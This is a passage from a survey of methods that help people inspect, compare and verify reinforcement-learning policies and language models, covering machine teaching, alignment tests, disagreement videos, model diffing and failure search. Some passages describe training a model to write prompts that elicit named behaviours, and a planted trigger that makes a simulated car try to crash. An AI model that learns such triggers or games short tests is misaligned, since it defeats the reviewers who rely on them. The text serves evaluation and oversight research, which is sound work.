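An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes keeps choosing the demonstration that most reduces the volume of the remaining weights. In tests on 20 random grids with eight features each, this algorithm at its most accurate setting chose 8.5 state-action pairs on average, and a simulated learner then picked the wrong action in 19% of states. SCOT chose 17.2 pairs, and the learner was wrong in 0.7% of states. SCOT took about a second, while the earlier algorithm took almost three hours. The earlier algorithm stopped too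 soon because it estimated the volume from random points, which is unreliable when there are many features.

Brown and Niekum also show that a learner can learn more from the same demonstrations by considering that a teacher chose them. Suppose a reviewer knows that the robot's designers picked the most revealing run available. If they show her a run over dry ground when they also had muddy layouts to choose from, she can infer that the robot probably treats mud no differently from dry ground. That inference would be a mistake if they had picked the run at random.

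The learners in these experiments were all computer programs. A person would have to compare each of the 17 choices with the right alternative and keep track of eight weights.

### Reviewers who infer imprecisely

The exact model assumes that a reviewer rejects a reward function as soon as she sees one path that isn't perfectly optimal under it. People can't judge paths that finely. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer's belief as a set of probabilities that she updates with each demonstration:

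P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξₙ | w)

P(w) is what the reviewer believed about the weights beforehand, and P(ξ | w) is how plausible the demonstrated path seems to her if the weights are w. In the exact model, P(ξ | w) is 1 if the path is optimal under w and 0 if it isn't. Huang and colleagues relaxed this in two ways. In one, the reviewer keeps any weights whose best path is close enough to the one she saw. In the other, she multiplies her confidence in each w by e^(−λd), where d is the distance between those two paths. They combined each version with three measures of distance: the reward lost, the physical distance between the paths, and whether the paths follow the same overall strategy, such as merging in front of another car or behind it.

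The choice of model affects which demonstrations are worth showing. If the penalty for mud were only one step, the two-step detour would lose the robot one unit of reward. With λ = 1 and distance measured by lost reward, seeing the detour reduces the plausibility of this penalty, relative to the true one, to 37% of what it was. A second such detour reduces it to 14%. Under the exact model, the second demonstration would be wasted because the first already rules this penalty out.

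In a user study, people saw examples of a simulated car's driving and then predicted how it would drive in new traffic situations. Their predictions were significantly better when the examples were chosen with one of the six approximate models than with the exact model. The other five did about as well as the exact model, so allowing for imprecision helped only when the researchers modeled the right kind.

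People also did better when the examples covered all of the car's driving strategies. If the car sometimes cut in front of others and sometimes braked and merged behind them, people needed to see both. The best results came from an algorithm that used an approximate model and favored full coverage. A reviewer who was only inferring weights might not need to see every strategy, so people may have been partly cataloging what the car does.

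### Starting from what the reviewer expects

A demonstration is informative only when compared with what else the robot might have done, and a person may never think of the alternatives that a computer considers. Standard inverse reinforcement learning generates alternatives by changing one action in the robot's path and then letting the robot carry on as usual. This can produce odd alternatives, such as a robot that first avoids the mud and later drives through it, which no set of weights would justify. A reviewer who has just seen the robot go around one patch of mud is more likely to expect it to go all the way around the next one too.

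Lee and colleagues built their 2022 method on these expectations. It samples weights that the reviewer might currently believe and computes the path that each would lead her to expect in every available layout. It then selects the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of her remaining beliefs, updates those beliefs and repeats. The researchers call this counterfactual scaffolding. They combined it with feature scaffolding, which introduces the features gradually, for example mud and steps first, then recharging and steps, then all three.

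The study used data from 212 of the 216 people recruited. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three games, then predicted the robot's path in new layouts. The table shows the share of correct predictions in each of the four groups.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-action alternatives, all features at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |
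| One-action alternatives, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Reviewer's expectations, all features at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Reviewer's expectations, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

With the groups pooled, selection by expectations gained seven percentage points on hard tests and lost seven on easy ones, with no significant effect overall. The table shows that the loss on easy tests came entirely from the group that saw all the features at once. The group that saw the features gradually under selection by expectations did as well as any other on easy tests and had the best score on hard ones. But it also reported the most mental effort, and its small overall lead could be due to chance.

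In each game, the demonstrations for all four groups ultimately ruled out the same share of possible weights, so in theory everyone received the same amount of information. But one group got 75% of the easy tests right, while the others got about 90%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. The constraints in a set of demonstrations are therefore only a rough guide to what people will learn from it.

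Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose a fully Bayesian version of the idea in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They give each action a score:

score(s, a) = P(a | s, true reward) ÷ average P(a | s, reward the reviewer might believe in)

The score is high when the robot is likely to take an action that the reviewer doesn't expect. If the robot would go round the mud with probability 0.9 and she puts the chance at 0.3, the detour scores 3. On dry ground, where both probabilities might be 0.9, the score is 1. The algorithm then plans a sequence of actions with a high total score, accounting for how her beliefs change as she watches. Unlike the 2017 method, it doesn't need a fixed list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The researchers report that it beat baseline methods in simulation, but they had not yet compared it with other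 machine-teaching methods or tried it on people.

### Finding out what the reviewer has learned

All of these methods only guess at what the reviewer believes. Testing her is the obvious way to find out. By 2022, Lee and colleagues already had a way to choose questions by difficulty, which they estimated from the share of the reviewer's plausible weights that would lead her to the right answer. People got 86% of the easy questions right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

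*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) then used tests to guide the teaching. Its program keeps many guesses about what the person believes, each a possible set of weights. A demonstration or a wrong answer makes some guesses more likely and others less likely. If the person fails a question about something the program had counted as learned, the program can restore guesses it had nearly ruled out, which the exact model can't do.

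The study recruited 206 people and analyzed 204, in three equal groups. One group saw a fixed series of demonstrations. A second group also took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they got it wrong. The third group received extra demonstrations and tests on whatever they had missed, until they got it right. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups. Afterward, everyone predicted the robot's path in six new layouts for each of two games. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path earned than the robot's own.

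Average regret was 0.42 with the fixed series and 0.24 with the full program, a reduction of 43%. Most of the gain came from the harder game, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The group that got only tests and feedback averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The results therefore support the full program, but they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing better demonstrations. Participants in the full program had also practiced the same kind of prediction they were later tested on.

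As in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments, people who were more accurate didn't feel more confident, and ratings of understanding were about the same in all three groups.

In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried another classroom technique. Math students tend to remember more after explaining and correcting someone else's mistake. Narayan took the most common wrong predictions from Lee and colleagues' earlier participants and presented them as the robot's path. One group explained and corrected the mistake. A second group predicted the path and explained their reasoning, and a control group only made predictions.

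Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret). According to the abstract, the techniques improve retention, but the data don't establish this. The study was also too small to rule out a benefit, with only eight to twelve people per group at the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40.

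The written explanations may be the more useful result. Narayan sorted the 25 people who wrote them by the kind of reasoning they used most. Fifteen reasoned from rewards and penalties. One of them, for example, wrote that reaching a green square would take too many extra steps to be worth it. Only two mainly copied what they had seen. The people who reasoned from rewards also tended to predict better. This supports inverse reinforcement learning as a model of the reviewer, at least for simple grid games where the robot weighs a few penalties against each other.

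### A driver's test for the policy

If the reviewer already knows what she wants from the policy, she can use the same constraints to test whether it does that, rather than to infer its objective. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driver's test, which gives any candidate the same short set of questions. The paper calls a policy aligned if, from every state, it earns as much reward as possible under the reviewer's reward function. An approximate version allows the policy to fall short by up to a small amount ε.

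Suppose a buyer wants a robot for which mud costs three steps. She gives it two layouts and asks which path it prefers:

- When the detour adds two steps, it should prefer the detour, so −w_mud + 2w_step > 0.
- When the detour adds four steps, it should prefer the mud, so w_mud − 4w_step > 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives −2w_step > 0, so a robot that passes must also penalize steps. Its penalty for a mud square must be between two and four times its penalty for a step, so it will go around a single mud square exactly when she wants it to. The inequalities have to be strict because a robot with all its weights at zero would satisfy the versions with ≥ but might take any path.

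Brown and colleagues prove that such a test can exactly verify alignment if the tester can ask for the robot's reward weights, its rewards, its estimates of future reward or its preferences between paths. In one of their examples, set on an island, two preference questions are enough. The proof assumes that the robot always acts to maximize some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the tester share.

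If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, no test can give an exact guarantee, because a robot that gives the right answer once might act differently in the same state the next time. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the states. A test built from SCOT's demonstrations was almost perfectly accurate in random grids and took fewer questions than one built from critical states, many of which were redundant. A third method, which directly used the states that gave rise to the essential constraints, needed even fewer questions but let more misaligned robots pass.

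Most people can't write down their own reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's preferences between pairs of driving paths. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

### If the reviewer imitates

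A reviewer may not think about objectives and may instead expect the robot to do what it did in the most similar example. SCOT serves such a reviewer poorly because it leaves out runs over dry ground, which provide no information about the weights, so she has no example to go by when the robot is on dry ground. She might also expect the robot to drive through mud in any layout that looks like the one with the four-step detour, even if the detour now takes only two steps.

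Lage and colleagues first tested their two kinds of summary on simulated learners to measure how much such a mismatch lowers accuracy. On the nine grid-world questions they later gave to people, each learner got at least 78% right with the summary built for it and at most 22% right with the summary built for the other learner. Guessing would have gotten 20% right.

The results from the 147 people in their study were less clear-cut. In the HIV-treatment task, 78% described copying from similar cases and only one person described inferring a goal. In the grid world, 15% described copying and 27% inferring, while the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who described inferring got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described copying, although these groups had only 20 and 11 members. Even among the people who inferred, the summary built for inference worked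 no better than the other. Some participants inferred an objective from a feature that wasn't in the model. They thought the robot was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colors of the squares mattered.

Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy more when a subject is unfamiliar. The results fit with Narayan's, since most people can picture the drawback of a longer walk but have no intuitions about blood markers. This would make inference a reasonable model of how people judge a delivery robot, but a risky one for a treatment program unless the reviewers are doctors. If nobody knows how the reviewers will reason, including some ordinary runs guards against a wrong guess and takes up only a few slots.

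### If the policy has no simple objective

SCOT computes the best policy for a given reward function, and its guarantee assumes demonstrations without errors. A trained policy may be worse than the best one. Suppose the delivery robot's designers gave it the right rewards, but it learned badly and gets stuck whenever two mud squares touch. SCOT's demonstrations would still show a robot that never gets stuck, because they are computed from the rewards. The reviewer would correctly learn what the designers wanted the robot to do, but might approve it without knowing that it gets stuck.

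Taking the demonstrations from the trained policy avoids this but can produce contradictions. If the robot takes a four-step detour around mud in one layout but crosses mud to avoid a two-step detour in another, the penalty for crossing mud must equal at least four steps and at most two. A reviewer who sees both runs learns that her picture of the robot is wrong, but if she sees only one, she will form a clear, false idea of its objective.

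The objective may also depend on a feature missing from the reviewer's list. A robot might avoid mud much more when its package is heavy. If all the demonstrations use light packages, they will be consistent with each other but still lead her to wrong predictions about heavy ones. Lee and colleagues rule out this problem in their studies by telling participants which features count.

Adding more features doesn't solve the problem. With a separate weight for every square on the map, a reward function can account for far more kinds of behavior, but a demonstration in one street then reveals nothing about the next. With only a few weights, a reviewer can generalize from a handful of examples because she assumes that the robot treats all mud alike. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be very complex and that a neural network could learn them. The mathematics then applies more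 widely, but a person can't easily reason about features she can't name.

The driver's test depends just as much on the policy having a coherent objective. Its few questions can stand for thousands of situations only because a robot that maximizes one reward function must act consistently in all of them. A policy that had memorized the right answers to the two mud questions would pass, but could do anything in a third layout. For a language-model agent, there is usually no agreed list of features and no proof that it maximizes any fixed reward. Its actions may also contradict its stated preferences. Passing a short test of this kind would therefore be evidence only about situations much like the ones in the test.

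## Showing where two policies act differently

A reviewer choosing between two policies needs to see where they would act differently. Separate summaries of two good policies often hide this, because the policies tend to act alike in the situations they rate as most important. Even if the summaries differ, they may show one self-driving car on a bridge and the other in a tunnel, so the reviewer doesn't learn what the first would have done in the tunnel. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm puts both policies in the same situations and shows some of the ones where their actions differ.

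### Two policies in one simulation

The algorithm needs a simulator that it can rewind. It treats one policy as the leader and the other as the "disagreer":

1. The leader plays. In every state, the algorithm also looks up the action that the disagreer would take.
2. If the two actions differ, the disagreer takes over for h steps while the algorithm records where it goes.
3. The algorithm rewinds to the state where they parted, and the leader carries on until the next disagreement.
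4. After ten games, the algorithm ranks the disagreements and makes a video of the top five, with both policies on the screen at once.
5. The policies swap roles, which produces a second video.

In Amitai and Amir's experiments, h was 5 for the game Frogger and 10 for highway driving. Each policy always had to take the action with its highest Q-value, so a difference in their actions couldn't be due to chance.

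The swap matters because the leader determines which situations come up. If a cautious delivery robot leads, the simulation may never reach the muddy shortcuts that a bolder robot regularly uses. The disagreer may also look worse than it is. For example, a robot that always recharges early might behave badly with an almost empty battery, but it only gets into that state when following a leader that lets the battery run down.

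### Ranking the disagreements

Many disagreements are trivial. If the destination is up and to the right, one robot may go up first and the other right first. Amitai and Amir scored each disagreement by where the policies ended up. They had also considered scoring it by how much better each policy rated its own action than the other's, but two policies can give each other's actions very low ratings and still end up in the same place, like two cars that overtake a truck on different sides.

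The two policies may have learned Q-values on different scales, so the algorithm first converts each policy's values to a range from 0 to 1:

Q′(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

The minimum and maximum are over all states and actions. A policy's value for a state is its highest Q′ there, and V(s) is the sum of the two policies' values. If s_L and s_D are the states that the leader and the disagreer reach after h steps, the importance of the disagreement is

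Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Suppose the leader takes the main street and the disagreer turns down a dead-end alley. The leader's Q-values range from −40 to 10 and the disagreer's from −200 to 50.

| State after h steps | Leader's value | Disagreer's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 5, converted to 0.9 | 0, converted to 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Alley | −15, converted to 0.5 | −50, converted to 0.6 | 1.1 |

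The importance is 0.6, on a scale that goes up to 2. If both robots had reached the same square, it would be 0.

A weakness of this formula is that one extreme estimate can remove nearly all of a policy's influence on the score. If the disagreer's lowest Q-value were −2,000 instead of −200, its values for the two states would be 0.98 and 0.95, and the score would depend almost entirely on the leader. The formula also ignores whatever happens during the h steps, because a Q-value counts only future reward. For example, a car may scrape a parked vehicle, drive on, and still end up in a good state.

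Differences in preference can cancel out, which is the most serious problem for a buyer. Suppose a fast car merges ahead of a truck and a cautious car merges behind it. The fast car's values are 0.9 for being ahead and 0.4 for being behind, and the cautious car's are the reverse. The two cars' values add up to 1.3 for either position, so the disagreement scores 0, even though the buyer wants to see this trade-off.

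*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) proposed a filter that would catch this case. It keeps a disagreement if both policies strongly favor their own actions, give similar values to the state where they part, and later give similar values to their own outcomes. In the truck example, each car's policy gives its own outcome a value of 0.9. The method then looks for features that differ between the two sets of outcomes, such as speed, and describes in words what each policy favors. But because each policy rates its own outcome, the filter can count a failure as a preference. For example, a robot that has never learned about steps may give a high value to being at the top of a staircase.

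### The hesitating frog

Amitai and Amir first tested their summaries on three policies for Frogger. An expert policy averaged 110,000 points, one that was worse at detecting approaching cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the expert's training averaged 50,000. The 74 participants judged which policy played better in each of the three pairs. One group watched DISAGREEMENTS videos, and the other watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each policy.

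DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on all three pairs. The effect sizes imply that the share of correct choices was about 49 percentage points higher on both pairs that included the expert and about 24 points higher on the other pair.

People in the HIGHLIGHTS group often distrusted the expert policy because it looked indecisive, even though it scored twice as much as either rival. One participant wrote that a weaker player "seems to have a plan and is going with it." Amitai and Amir suspect that this impression came from one of the five clips, in which the expert's frog jumped between logs as if undecided.

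The clip may also have made DISAGREEMENTS look better than it is, since the advantage was twice as large on the pairs with the expert. A different HIGHLIGHTS summary of the expert might have narrowed the gap. Besides choosing different states, DISAGREEMENTS showed both policies on one screen, and Amitai and Amir slowed its videos down so that people could follow them. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing disagreements from the benefit of seeing both policies respond to the same situation. To test this, researchers could take the states HIGHLIGHTS selects and show what both policies do in each.

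### Mixed results on the highway

The second study used three driving policies, all rewarded for avoiding collisions. One also earned reward for driving fast with a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from all nearby cars, and the third for driving fast in the right-hand lane. The 45 participants saw both kinds of summary and judged which of two policies more strongly showed a given trait, such as keeping its distance.

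DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS on only one of the two pairs (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute that difference mostly to chance. The HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car all happened to show it in the right-hand lane, which made it look like the policy rewarded for being there.

Some DISAGREEMENTS clips also happened to give a false impression of how the policies usually drive, even though both cars faced the same traffic. In these clips, the clear-lane policy had no cars in front of it and drove faster than the right-lane policy, which made it seem less concerned about distance. People did worse on the question about distance with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.187).

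Neither study found a significant difference in how confident people were, even among those in the Frogger study who chose correctly. Most participants in the highway study considered the two kinds of summary equally useful.

### When a contrast doesn't help

A contrast that helps a reviewer choose between two policies may not help her predict what either will do. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict a policy's next move in a maze using a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. One kind of tree always gave the action. The other sometimes indicated only that the policy would do the same as "Alice", whose simple rule the participants had memorized. The second kind resembles telling the owner of a self-driving car only what has changed since the last version.

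When the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive one, people were generally faster with it or found the task easier. Even when the complete tree was about twice as large, there was no significant difference. Referring back to Alice's rule seems to have taken enough effort to cancel out the benefit of a shorter explanation. Someone who has driven the old car for years may find this easier than people who had just learned Alice's rule.

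*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested game images altered to show what would change a policy's action. In its user study, the images helped people understand the policies' strategies but did not help them choose the right policy for a task.

### What disagreements leave out

DISAGREEMENTS never shows a mistake that both policies make. Suppose two delivery robots both drive straight down any flight of steps they meet. Because they choose the same action there, the algorithm records nothing, and the reviewer could pick the better robot when she should have rejected both. Comparisons of language-model agents can miss shared failures too. In the side-by-side reviews of coding agents in *AgentLens* (2026), two agents that fail identically score a tie. A reviewer who may reject both policies therefore needs some examples chosen without regard to their differences.

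The clips don't show how often the policies differ, either. The video contains five disagreements whether the policies differ in half of all states or in one out of a thousand. Since the algorithm records every disagreement, it could easily report the share of the leader's states in which the policies disagreed. That figure would still include harmless differences, such as going up before going right, and it wouldn't give either policy's failure rate, which has to be estimated separately.

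### Comparing two versions of a language model

A single difference means even less with a language model, because the same model may answer a question differently each time. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) took an approach close to DISAGREEMENTS. They selected the prompts on which two models' answers differed most in meaning, avoided prompts too similar to those already chosen, and asked people which answer was better. This can rank models, but someone deciding whether to upgrade also needs to know which differences recur.

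Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, developed Spotlight, a method for this, and tested it on people. It collects many answers from each version, typically 500, and uses data mining to find sets of words that appear systematically more often in one version's answers. A person then reads the answers with these word patterns as a guide. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini and asked for stories about a Dr. Li, the number of stories with the pattern "breakfast, oatmeal" rose from 0 to 305 out of 500. When they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, the number of stories with a female Dr. Li rose from 220 to 393.

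Hedderich and colleagues recruited 50 people for the user study and analyzed the answers of 47. Each person saw two pairs of text groups, with ten short texts in each group, and described any general differences within each pair. All the texts came from the same model, so the study tested the reading task, not an actual model upgrade. In one pair, the groups came from different prompts and differed in the gender of a doctor. In the other, they differed in the crops on a farm. Both groups of farm texts came from a single prompt, and the researchers replaced the crops in one group by hand so that nothing else differed systematically. Each person saw the word pattern for only one of the pairs.

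Without the pattern, fewer than 60% noticed the doctor's gender and only 25% noticed the crops. Significantly more people found each difference with the pattern, but this is a generous test because the hint "maize, beans" almost states the answer. The study shows that people can use a correct hint, but not how they would handle a long list of patterns or a change in tone that no set of words captures.

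People also reported differences that weren't there. On the farm texts, 54% of people without the pattern described another difference, such as the use of machinery or the size of the farm, as did 43% of those with the pattern. A reviewer who compares five clips of one policy with five of another faces the same risk, and the indecisive frog may be an example of this mistake.

Other recent methods describe the differences in sentences, but researchers have mostly checked these descriptions with language models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and had a language model summarize the recurring differences. They then used new prompts to measure how often each difference appeared and how reliably it pointed to the right model. A difference can be reliable but rare. In one comparison,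 harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of cases, but it always pointed to the model that the researchers had trained on risky financial advice. A reviewer reading a few random answers would probably miss it.

A fixed set of prompts may never trigger a rare difference. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a language-model agent that writes its own prompts, compares two models' answers and follows up on anything suspicious. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. The agent usually did better with two models to compare than with one. In one test, the researchers changed how a model indented code. The agent detected the change when it could compare the model with the original, but an agent with access only to the altered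 model instead reported that the model tended to reuse characters' names.

The agent was better at finding what had changed than at working out when the new behavior occurred. A reviewer needs to know both to judge whether the behavior will come up in her own use. Neither this agent nor the methods that Kempf and colleagues tested could detect that one model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They found other real differences, such as shorter answers, that the model's makers hadn't intended.

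Goodfire's *model diff amplification* tries to make rare changes in behavior easier to find by exaggerating them. Before a language model picks its next word, it scores every candidate. The method takes the score after training and adds α times the change that training caused. If a word's score rose from 1 to 2 and α is 10, the new score is 12. An unusual behavior may then appear after far fewer attempts. But neither version of the model would normally write the resulting text, so a reviewer should check whether the behavior also appears in ordinary answers.

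## Finding failures and deciding which ones to show

If the delivery robot's recorded runs include no steps, someone has to put it at the top of a staircase, at least in simulation, and see what happens. If it drives on, they have found a counterexample, meaning a situation in which a policy breaks a requirement that people thought it met. A reviewer deciding whether to deploy the robot needs to see such cases. Someone has to search for them and then choose a few to show her, since the search may find far more failures than she has time for.

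### Searching for a counterexample

A search for failures needs a requirement that a computer can check. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) use a function F(s) that is 1 if a failure occurs in state s and 0 otherwise. They mostly count crashes as failures, but point out that a car owner who cares about energy might also count wasted fuel.

A yes-or-no check gives a search little to go on, because all the runs that don't fail look equally good. A margin is more useful. Suppose the robot must never come within half a meter of a pedestrian. For a run that begins from starting conditions x, let

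m(x) = (smallest distance to a pedestrian during the run) − 0.5

The run fails if m(x) is below zero. The conditions x might include the robot's battery charge, the layout of the street, and where the pedestrian starts and how fast she walks. A simple search for the smallest margin works like this:

1. Run the policy from 100 random starting conditions and compute each margin.
2. Keep the ten conditions with the smallest margins.
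3. Make small changes to these ten, such as having the pedestrian set off a second later, to produce 100 new conditions.
4. Repeat until a margin falls below zero or the computing budget runs out.

If one starting condition in 100,000 leads to a failure, random testing needs about 100,000 runs on average to find one. The guided search may need far fewer if the failures lie close to near misses. But if the robot fails only at one exact battery level and looks safe at the levels on either side, the margin can't guide the search toward the failure. So a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Formal verification sometimes can, but it requires a precise model of the policy and its surroundings.

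A search for any failure at all often turns up absurd ones. Nothing in the four steps above rules out a pedestrian who sprints backward into the robot, and no policy could avoid her. One remedy is to look for the most likely failure, which means choosing x to

maximize P(x), subject to m(x) < 0

where P(x) is how probable the conditions are in ordinary use. Safety engineers use a version of this called adaptive stress testing. Suppose the pedestrian's speed varies from second to second around her usual pace, following a normal distribution. The probability of a particular walk is then proportional to e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of her squared deviations, measured in standard deviations. A single lurch of five standard deviations gives S = 25. Four seconds in a row at one standard deviation above her usual pace give S = 4. If both walks end in a collision, the second is about e^10.5, or 36,000,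 times as likely, so it is the one the search should return.

This is only as good as the model of pedestrians behind P(x). The single most likely failure also may not belong to the most common kind. Many slightly different collisions at a crossing, each fairly unlikely, can together be more probable than the single most likely failure.

With a language model, the starting conditions are text, and changing a word at a time seldom leads smoothly toward a failure. Researchers can instead train a second language model to write prompts that elicit a named behavior. Training adjusts the writer to increase

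average of J(x, y) − β · D

Here x is a prompt, y is the tested model's answer, and J is a judge's score for how clearly the answer shows the behavior. D measures how far the writer has drifted from the text it produced before training, and β sets the weight on D. If β is too small, the prompts may turn into gibberish that happens to score well, while too large a β keeps them so ordinary that they don't elicit the behavior. Training also rewards the writer for repeating prompts that worked before, so the writer may need a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones.

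Most of these ideas predate today's agents. In 2019, Rupprecht and colleagues used a generative model to create situations that exposed an agent's weaknesses (described in *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025). In 2020, another group found corner cases by using a formal description of the environment and what the agent was supposed to do, but this took a lot of manual work. By 2022, researchers were using language models to look for harmful answers from other language models.

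### Which failures to show

The table lists five delivery robot failures that a search might find, with made-up estimates of how common and serious each one is.

| Failure | Times per million trips | Cost each time | Rank by likelihood | Rank by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck where two mud squares touch | 20,000 | $10 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes a charging station and runs flat in the road | 4,000 | $200 | 2 | 3 |
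| Knocks over a parked bicycle | 2,500 | $150 | 3 | 4 |
| Drives down a flight of steps | 200 | $5,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Pulls out in front of a cyclist | 1 | $100,000 | 5 | 1 |

If the reviewer has time for two clips, ranking by likelihood would show her the mud and the flat battery, and she might conclude that the robot is a minor nuisance. Ranking by severity would show her the cyclist and the steps, and she would probably refuse to let it out. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a third ranking. The steps cost $1,000,000 per million trips, the flat battery $800,000, and the cyclist, in last place, $100,000. But if the robot actually pulled out in front of a cyclist 20 times per million trips, that failure would rank first. The search can't supply these numbers, because finding a failure shows only that it can happen.

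Realism is different from likelihood. A one-in-a-million accident can be realistic, but a cyclist who appears out of nowhere a meter in front of the robot is a simulator fault. It makes sense to discard simulator faults, but a strict filter will also discard strange events that do happen. Two people carrying a large mirror across the road might look like a glitch, yet this is the kind of event that training would have missed.

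Diversity matters because the 20 most severe failures may all involve the same cyclist at slightly different speeds. Grouping failures by how they look is easy, but it may separate the steps in daylight from the steps at night. Grouping by cause would be better, but somebody has to work out the causes first.

A failure should also be reproducible. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 1% of attempts at a task. A search that tries the task 200 times has an 87% chance of finding this failure at least once, but a reviewer who then runs the task ten times will most likely never see it. Both results are accurate, so the clip should be shown with the number of attempts the search made. Replaying a simulation with the same random events doesn't solve this, since it shows only that one run fails.

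Minimality means showing the smallest change that turns success into failure. If the robot stops to recharge at 31% battery but drives past the station at 30% and runs flat, the pair of clips shows the reviewer where the problem begins. A single clip with a low battery, wet ground and a heavy package doesn't show her which of them mattered. A tester can often simplify such a case by removing one condition at a time and leaving it out if the robot still fails. However, failures at the boundary tend to be mild. The robot may run flat one square from the door, which makes the fault look less serious than it is. Removing conditions may also make the street look less realistic.

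### Showing how a failure could have been avoided

ACTER looks for the smallest change in a policy's actions that would have turned a failure into a success. It takes the last few actions before a crash (five in the highway simulator), generates many variations, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to combine and mutate them over several rounds. It keeps only sequences that would have avoided the crash with the other cars behaving as they did. Among these, it looks for sequences that change few actions, change them as little and as late as possible, and would still work if the other cars had behaved differently.

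These aims conflict, so Gajcin and Dusparic score each one separately. Their algorithm keeps a sequence unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A reviewer might then see that the car would usually have avoided the crash by braking slightly, and nearly always by braking early and changing lanes.

The tested policy crashed in 247 of its recorded highway runs. ACTER found changes to the policy's actions that avoided 89% of these crashes. A simpler method, which picked a single action by its HIGHLIGHTS importance score and tried random replacements, avoided only 23%. ACTER's solutions still worked in 85% of variations in the traffic, compared with 66% for the HIGHLIGHTS version, but they changed about one and a half actions on average instead of one. The averages cover different sets of crashes, so the gap between 85% and 66% may be partly due to which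 crashes each method could solve.

A search like this could also help choose which clips to show. If it finds no way to avoid a crash, the pedestrian may have run into the robot, and the clip is probably not worth showing. But for the remaining 11% of highway crashes, where the search found no solution, one might have existed more than five actions back, or the algorithm might have missed it.

A study with 60 people then tested whether seeing the solutions helps. Each person saw ten crashes with explanations. One group saw which action the car should have changed and what it should have done instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action responsible and correct it.

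| | Shown what to do instead | Shown only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The solutions made no difference to how well people did, but people who had seen them felt significantly more confident that they understood the car (p = 0.034). They also rated the explanations as more useful and more detailed. This is a problem for someone about to approve a policy, because they may feel more confident without understanding the policy any better.

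Every participant in the study received explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped at all. It also tested whether people could diagnose new crashes, which is harder than understanding the one on the screen. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect the task was too complex for non-experts, who had to follow a chain of events instead of a single state. They hope to find out whether developers would benefit more.

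### Letting the reviewer look for herself

ASQ-IT lets the reviewer ask for situations herself, whereas in the methods described so far a program chooses what she sees. The system first records many runs of a policy and labels each moment with simple facts from a list an expert wrote, such as "in lane 1" or "behind a car". The reviewer then uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. For example, she could ask for clips where the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind anyone. The system translates her description into a formula in temporal logic, which can express things like "eventually" and "until", and finds the stretches of recording that match. The menus for highway driving allow 30,000 different queries.

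Amitai and colleagues first checked whether ordinary people could use the menus. They recruited 40 people to match queries with clips and with descriptions in words, and analyzed the answers of 38. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

The main study asked people to find a planted fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning saw two clips of the fault and guessed what triggered it. Eight then used ASQ-IT to check their guesses, while the other five looked through 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

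| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
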